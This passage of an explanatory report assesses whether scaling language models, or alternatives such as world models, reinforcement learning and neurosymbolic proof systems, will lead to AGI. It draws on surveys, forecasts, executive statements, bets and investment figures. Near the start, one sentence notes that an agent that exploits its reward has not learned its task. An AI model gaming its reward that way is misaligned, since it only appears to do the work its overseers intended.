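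Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks language models have an advantage here. He told the publication Transformer that models trained on human writing pick up an approximation of human values, which developers can then adjust. An agent that learns only from its own rewards would lack this starting point. His point is about safety, but it also applies to capability, because an agent that exploits its reward has not learned the task.

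Speed is another obstacle. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. If each trial were a business decision that took a month to play out, the same number of trials would take over 3.6 million years when run one after another. A company could run many in parallel, but not tens of millions.

Agents could practise in a learned world model instead. In 2025 Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap described one such agent, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model. It then mined diamonds in the real game, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. That is still remarkable for an agent that had never practised in the real game, but it depended on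 recordings of human players, and any errors in the learned model would become errors in the agent.

### Proof systems that combine search and symbols

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties, because a program can check a proof in seconds. It is also where systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules have done best.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests something to add to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the engine tries again. The researchers trained the language model on 100 million artificial examples and no human proofs. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems, the two together solved 25, and GPT-4 solved none.

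AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's loop to the rest of Olympiad mathematics. A transformer with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on code and mathematics, proposes the next steps of a proof in Lean. A tree search explores them, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. DeepMind translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each one and trained on those before answering.

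At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof spent two to three days on some problems, while the contestants had nine hours for all six. Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof as an early product of the "era of experience". This is partly fair, since most of its training came from its own attempts, but it started from human mathematics.

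Google's Gemini Deep Think, a language model, scored 35 points at the next Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, without using Lean or a geometry engine. The best specialised hybrid had led general language models for about a year. The later proofs of open problems used Lean again, but mostly to check arguments that language models had found. Symbolic software has survived as a tool that language models use, which makes it an extension.

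### Searching for programs

Chollet founded the company Ndea with Mike Knoop in January 2025 to develop program synthesis guided by deep learning. He thinks neural networks are good at intuition, or recognising what a situation resembles, but poor at exact reasoning in new situations. A program is exact, and a learner can sometimes find the right one from two or three examples.

There can be too many possible programs to test. With 100 basic operations, there are 100^8, or 10^16, ways to combine eight of them in a row. Testing them all at a million a second would take over 300 years. If a neural network could narrow each step to five plausible operations, there would be only 5^8 = 390,625 programs to test, which would take less than half a second at the same speed. But the network has to be reliable. If its five suggestions include the right operation 90 per cent of the time at each step,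 they will include it at all eight steps in only 43 per cent of cases.

Language models can supply that intuition because they are trained on a great deal of code, and Ryan Greenblatt's early success on ARC with GPT-4o relied on it. Jeremy Berman led the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard in 2024 with a similar method that also improved its best programs over several rounds. In 2025 he replaced the Python programs with instructions in plain English and used a newer model to carry them out, and his score rose from 53.6 to 79.6 per cent. The newer model probably accounts for much of the gain, but the result still suggests that the cycle of proposing, testing and revising matters more than having a formal language, at least on these puzzles.

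Ndea's search would have to find programs that language models would not generate in order to take machine intelligence to a new level. It might do this by building its own library of useful operations, so that an eight-step program from one problem could be used as a single step in the next. That would also be a form of lasting learning, which current models lack.

Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, has a similar hope for scientific ideas. He compares a language model to a very dense net, which more data and parameters make finer but which will always have holes. He thinks a fixed network can recombine what it has stored but can't form new concepts, while people can because they keep revising a web of connected ideas. His system therefore joins a language model to a symbolic structure of concepts that can change after training.

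In an early demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The company says its system proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing, and that the design worked. Transformer's reporter and her editor then gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced a similar design that looked passable to them, although neither is an engineer. Scientists have published papers on lattices modelled on butterfly wings for decades, so the idea was probably in Claude's training data.

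A better test would use a problem with no published answer. Cao's argument implies that a language model should fail at such problems even with many attempts and a reliable way to check them. The recent proofs in mathematics count against the broadest version of that claim, unless the unreleased model behind some of them contains a component that OpenAI has not described. A narrower version could still be true, because Cao is concerned with inventing new terms, and those systems were answering questions that mathematicians had already posed, in terms they had mostly already defined.

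## What experts, forecasters and investors expect

No laboratory is known to have trained a JEPA world model, a pure reinforcement learner or a neurosymbolic system on the budget of a frontier language model, so anyone choosing a research direction now has to rely on judgement. Researchers, forecasters, company heads and investors have publicly stated their views, though few addressed exactly whether a new direction would take machine intelligence to levels that scaling alone would not reach.

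### The AAAI survey

The most quoted figure comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conducted of its community for a report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that, in the survey's words, "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

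AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research, so most worked outside the companies that train frontier models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with a body), so the question on AGI may have had far fewer than 475 answers. If only 31 per cent, or 147 people, answered it, the random error would be about seven percentage points either way, which is much too small to overturn the majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to choose the topic.

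The wording of the question matters more than the sample, because researchers with very different views could give the same answer. Suppose one thinks language models need only a lasting memory to reach AGI, a second thinks they should stop predicting tokens, and a third thinks no method will ever produce AGI. All three could answer "very unlikely". A fourth might agree with the first on every technical point but answer "likely" because they count better memory as part of current approaches.

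The meaning of "current" has also changed. AAAI prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so some respondents may have taken the word to mean little more than larger pretraining runs. Anyone answering the same question in late 2026 would be judging methods that include a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Press reports made the result look more specific than it was. The Decoder's headline applied it to language models, and Fortune (2025) presented it as support for Yann LeCun's view that scaling them up won't lead to human-level AI. But the survey's phrase "current AI approaches" could also cover robotics, game-playing agents and symbolic software. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers expected AGI to need new ideas, but it doesn't show how many expected a replacement for the transformer.

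AAAI also asked what share of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason at a human level, and 61.8 per cent of respondents put the minimum at half or more. Four months after the report, Gemini Deep Think achieved its Olympiad result without a symbolic engine, which weakens that view. Defenders of the majority view can point out that language models now routinely run programs and proof checkers, and nobody has said how to calculate what percentage of such a system is symbolic.

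### Forecasts of a date

The large forecasting surveys mostly cover when machines will reach human level, not how. Sarma and colleagues review the main ones. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. In the same 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions described roughly the same achievement.

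On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The expected wait therefore fell from about 50 years to about seven, contrary to researchers' accusation that AI forecasters always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. Metaculus uses a less demanding definition of AGI than the expert surveys do, which partly explains why their forecasts differ.

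Forecasts based on computing power have also moved earlier. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford as much compute as various comparisons with the brain suggest they need. Her median was around 2050, and later analyses with updated trends give about 2030. Sarma and colleagues note that such models assume that enough compute will produce AGI. These forecasts therefore can't be evidence for the scaling position.

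Forecasters who expect AGI soon may still think it requires a new paradigm. Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" mostly expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, though the more sceptical of them expect it in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, and may hold any view about methods. The first two groups' dates overlap in the 2030s, and Scott Alexander's estimate of the wait for a new paradigm implies that one could easily arrive that soon. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. A decade from then is 2034, which is within two years of the Metaculus median.

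Researchers directed language models to write most of the RAND text, then checked and revised it. Its three groups are a convenient summary of published positions, but nobody has counted how many experts belong to each.

One forecast in the review has had an early test. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent or higher and another quarter at 30 per cent or lower. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stands, AI solved one about fourteen years before the deadline, and the more confident quarter judged more accurately how far present methods, or closely related ones, could go in mathematics.

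### What the heads of laboratories say

Dario Amodei is the clearest advocate of current methods among the heads of the large laboratories. According to Sarma and colleagues, he expects a loop in which systems good at coding and research produce the next generation of models. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted models at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. If machines do much of the research, his forecast could come true even with a final architecture different from today's.

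Demis Hassabis gave even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing on the way to AGI. In a podcast that Transformer quotes, he described the alternative as existing techniques scaling up to AGI "with some innovation". Neither possibility was scaling with no changes of method.

Ilya Sutskever makes a stronger claim when he says AI is returning to an "age of research", because he expects present methods to keep improving and still fall short. In the same November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Sutskever and LeCun have each founded a company based on his own view, and Amodei's company raises money on the strength of its language models, so none of the three is neutral.

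Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that he would bet on someone finding an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus calls this a significant retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

The two statements are compatible, however, because a better architecture could exist without being necessary for AGI. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from the LSTM to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 budgets. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so a gain of that size equals a little over four years of growth. Another such gain would be very valuable commercially, but Altman didn't say that AGI was impossible without it. He also suggested using today's models to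 look for the new architecture.

Marcus says other company heads are losing faith in scaling, but some of his evidence is weak. He cites Elon Musk's statement that xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a model. Either could be the result of bad management or bad luck, even if scaling works well at other companies.

Observer reports that in June 2026 LeCun called building better language models "kind of a slow way" to human-level AI. In July he was again calling them a dead end. If they are only slow, a replacement would save time and money, as a better constant or exponent does. It would reach a level they can't only if they are a dead end. LeCun's best-known arguments are for the dead-end claim, but the claim that language models are slow is much easier to defend after the results of 2026.

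### How earlier predictions turned out

Both camps have made predictions definite enough to check, or soon will have:

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Wrong, if a correct answer in words counts |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong on most measures of capability |
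| Marcus, May 2022 | By 2029, AI will manage at most two of five difficult tasks | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | Wrong |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | Too hedged to fail |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Nearly due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Nobel-level models in several fields within one to two years | Due by January 2028 |
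| LeCun, June 2026 | No "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2027 | Due at the end of 2027 |

The sceptics have done worst when they predicted that language models would keep making a particular mistake. LeCun said in an interview that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn the table example, because nobody writes such obvious things down. GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind a little over a year later. In 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. Told that someone had put two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. When Scott Alexander tried such prompts on GPT-3 in 2022, it got most of them right. This is unusually direct evidence for scaling because GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2, although OpenAI had by then also tuned it to follow instructions.

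LeCun's newer examples are tasks that are harder to learn from text. In his debate with Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he pointed out that no robot could clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher. Robots built on language models have since tidied kitchens they had not seen before, but no company has shown one that does a household's chores reliably. Doing those chores reliably is a fair test of his view, provided he would accept success by a robot built on a language model.

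Marcus's five tasks are also demanding. The system has to follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check. Cooking seems further off than the proof task, on which a strict judge would probably count the mismatch between OpenAI's Lean proof and its written Navier–Stokes paper as a failure.

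Marcus has been right so far about his broadest claim, that scaling would not lead to AGI. But that claim can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives, and even then he could credit new methods that developers had added. Supporters of scaling were right that capability would keep rising, and their errors have mostly been about dates. A missed date is weak evidence against scaling, which may only be slower than they hoped.

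The last two entries in the table are the most useful because they conflict. "Country of geniuses" is Amodei's phrase for what he expects powerful AI to amount to. If his Davos forecast comes true before the end of 2027, LeCun will have been wrong about the date, though he could still be right about the method if the system has a new core. If it doesn't, Amodei will have been wrong, and LeCun's company will have had nearly two years to show results.

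### The bet on the transformer

Machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a formal wager on whether a model with a "Transformer-like" architecture will still hold the best results on most natural language processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush bet against it.

With the deadline close, Frankle is in the stronger position. In June 2026, TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) still described the transformer as the reference architecture for serious AI because it had the best record of improving with scale. Forecasters also favoured the transformer, but with differing confidence. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98 per cent in October 2025, with only 19 forecasters. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, stood at 64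 per cent in April 2026.

Part of that gap may come from doubts about how a judge would read the terms. "Transformer-like" is loose enough that people could disagree about whether it covers hybrids. The best model in Nvidia's comparison, for example, used attention in only 7 per cent of its layers. The designs of the leading commercial models are also secret, so a judge may have to guess the design of the record-holding model.

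Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a stricter rule, under which attention must be the main way the model passes information between tokens, though linear attention and other close variants count. Its probability stood at 44 per cent in February 2026. The market would resolve "no" if the first AGI were a language model with mostly state-space layers, even one trained in the usual way, so a "no" would not require the kind of system LeCun or David Silver wants to build.

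A win for Frankle would not prove that the transformer is the best architecture. One trader on Manifold stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop searching for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If so, the transformer kept its lead partly because few people tried to beat it. The bet also covers only language benchmarks, which would not measure progress in other areas, such as a world model that controls robots, even if that progress were great.

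### Where the money goes

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer. Its investors include Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion the next month. According to Transformer, World Labs raised $1 billion and Odyssey raised $310 million, both to build world models, and the neurosymbolic start-up Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million.

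By contrast, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. All five start-ups together raised less than 0.5% of that amount.

But a start-up's money has to cover several years of salaries and experiments, while most of the $725 billion goes on data centres and equipment that also serve existing customers. Much of that equipment could train a JEPA model as easily as a language model, so the spending is largely a bet on demand for computing. It is evidence against only those ideas that need a different kind of chip. The comparison also leaves out the large laboratories' own research on alternatives, such as Noam Shazeer's work at OpenAI, and they don't publish what they spend on it.

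Sarma and colleagues give more reasons to be cautious about treating investment as a forecast. The companies that spend the most also make the boldest claims about AGI, so the spending and the claims are not independent. A company may spend heavily because it fears a rival will get there first, even if it doubts that anyone will. And a handful of very rich firms with few other investments as attractive would invest heavily in AI anyway.

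A valuation is just as hard to interpret. Suppose AMI Labs would be worth $1 trillion if its method worked and nothing if it failed. A fair price of $3.5 billion would then imply a 0.35 per cent chance of success, if we ignore the wait for a return and any later share issues. If success were worth only $50 billion, the same price would imply a 7 per cent chance. The company also plans products for factories, health care and wearable devices, which could repay its investors even if it never reached human-level intelligence.

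The small share could mean that informed people think the alternatives have poor prospects. A method that halved one year's $725 billion bill would save about $360 billion. By that rough measure, spending $2 billion to test an idea makes sense if it has at least a one in 180 chance of working. The four companies can easily afford such tests, so if they aren't running many, they may think the odds are worse than that.

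But a lack of money may not be holding the research back. Early work on a new idea is cheap (LeWorldModel needed only a few hours on a single GPU), and a billion dollars can't buy an insight that nobody has had. A company that pays for a breakthrough may also fail to keep it to itself, as Google did with the transformer, which makes testing a new idea less valuable to the company funding it. Investors usually fund a small trial first and a large one only if the first succeeds, so an untested idea attracts little money no matter how good it turns out to be.

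Both mistakes have precedents. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense as rules, received about $500 million over a decade and never became the basis of a general system. In 2013 Google paid a reported $44 million for the company founded by AlexNet's three inventors. Investors' response to the first large trial is more informative than the amount they first invest. If AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence publishes scaling curves that improve faster than those of language models, and the large laboratories still decline to copy the method, that will be much better evidence than a small budget is today.
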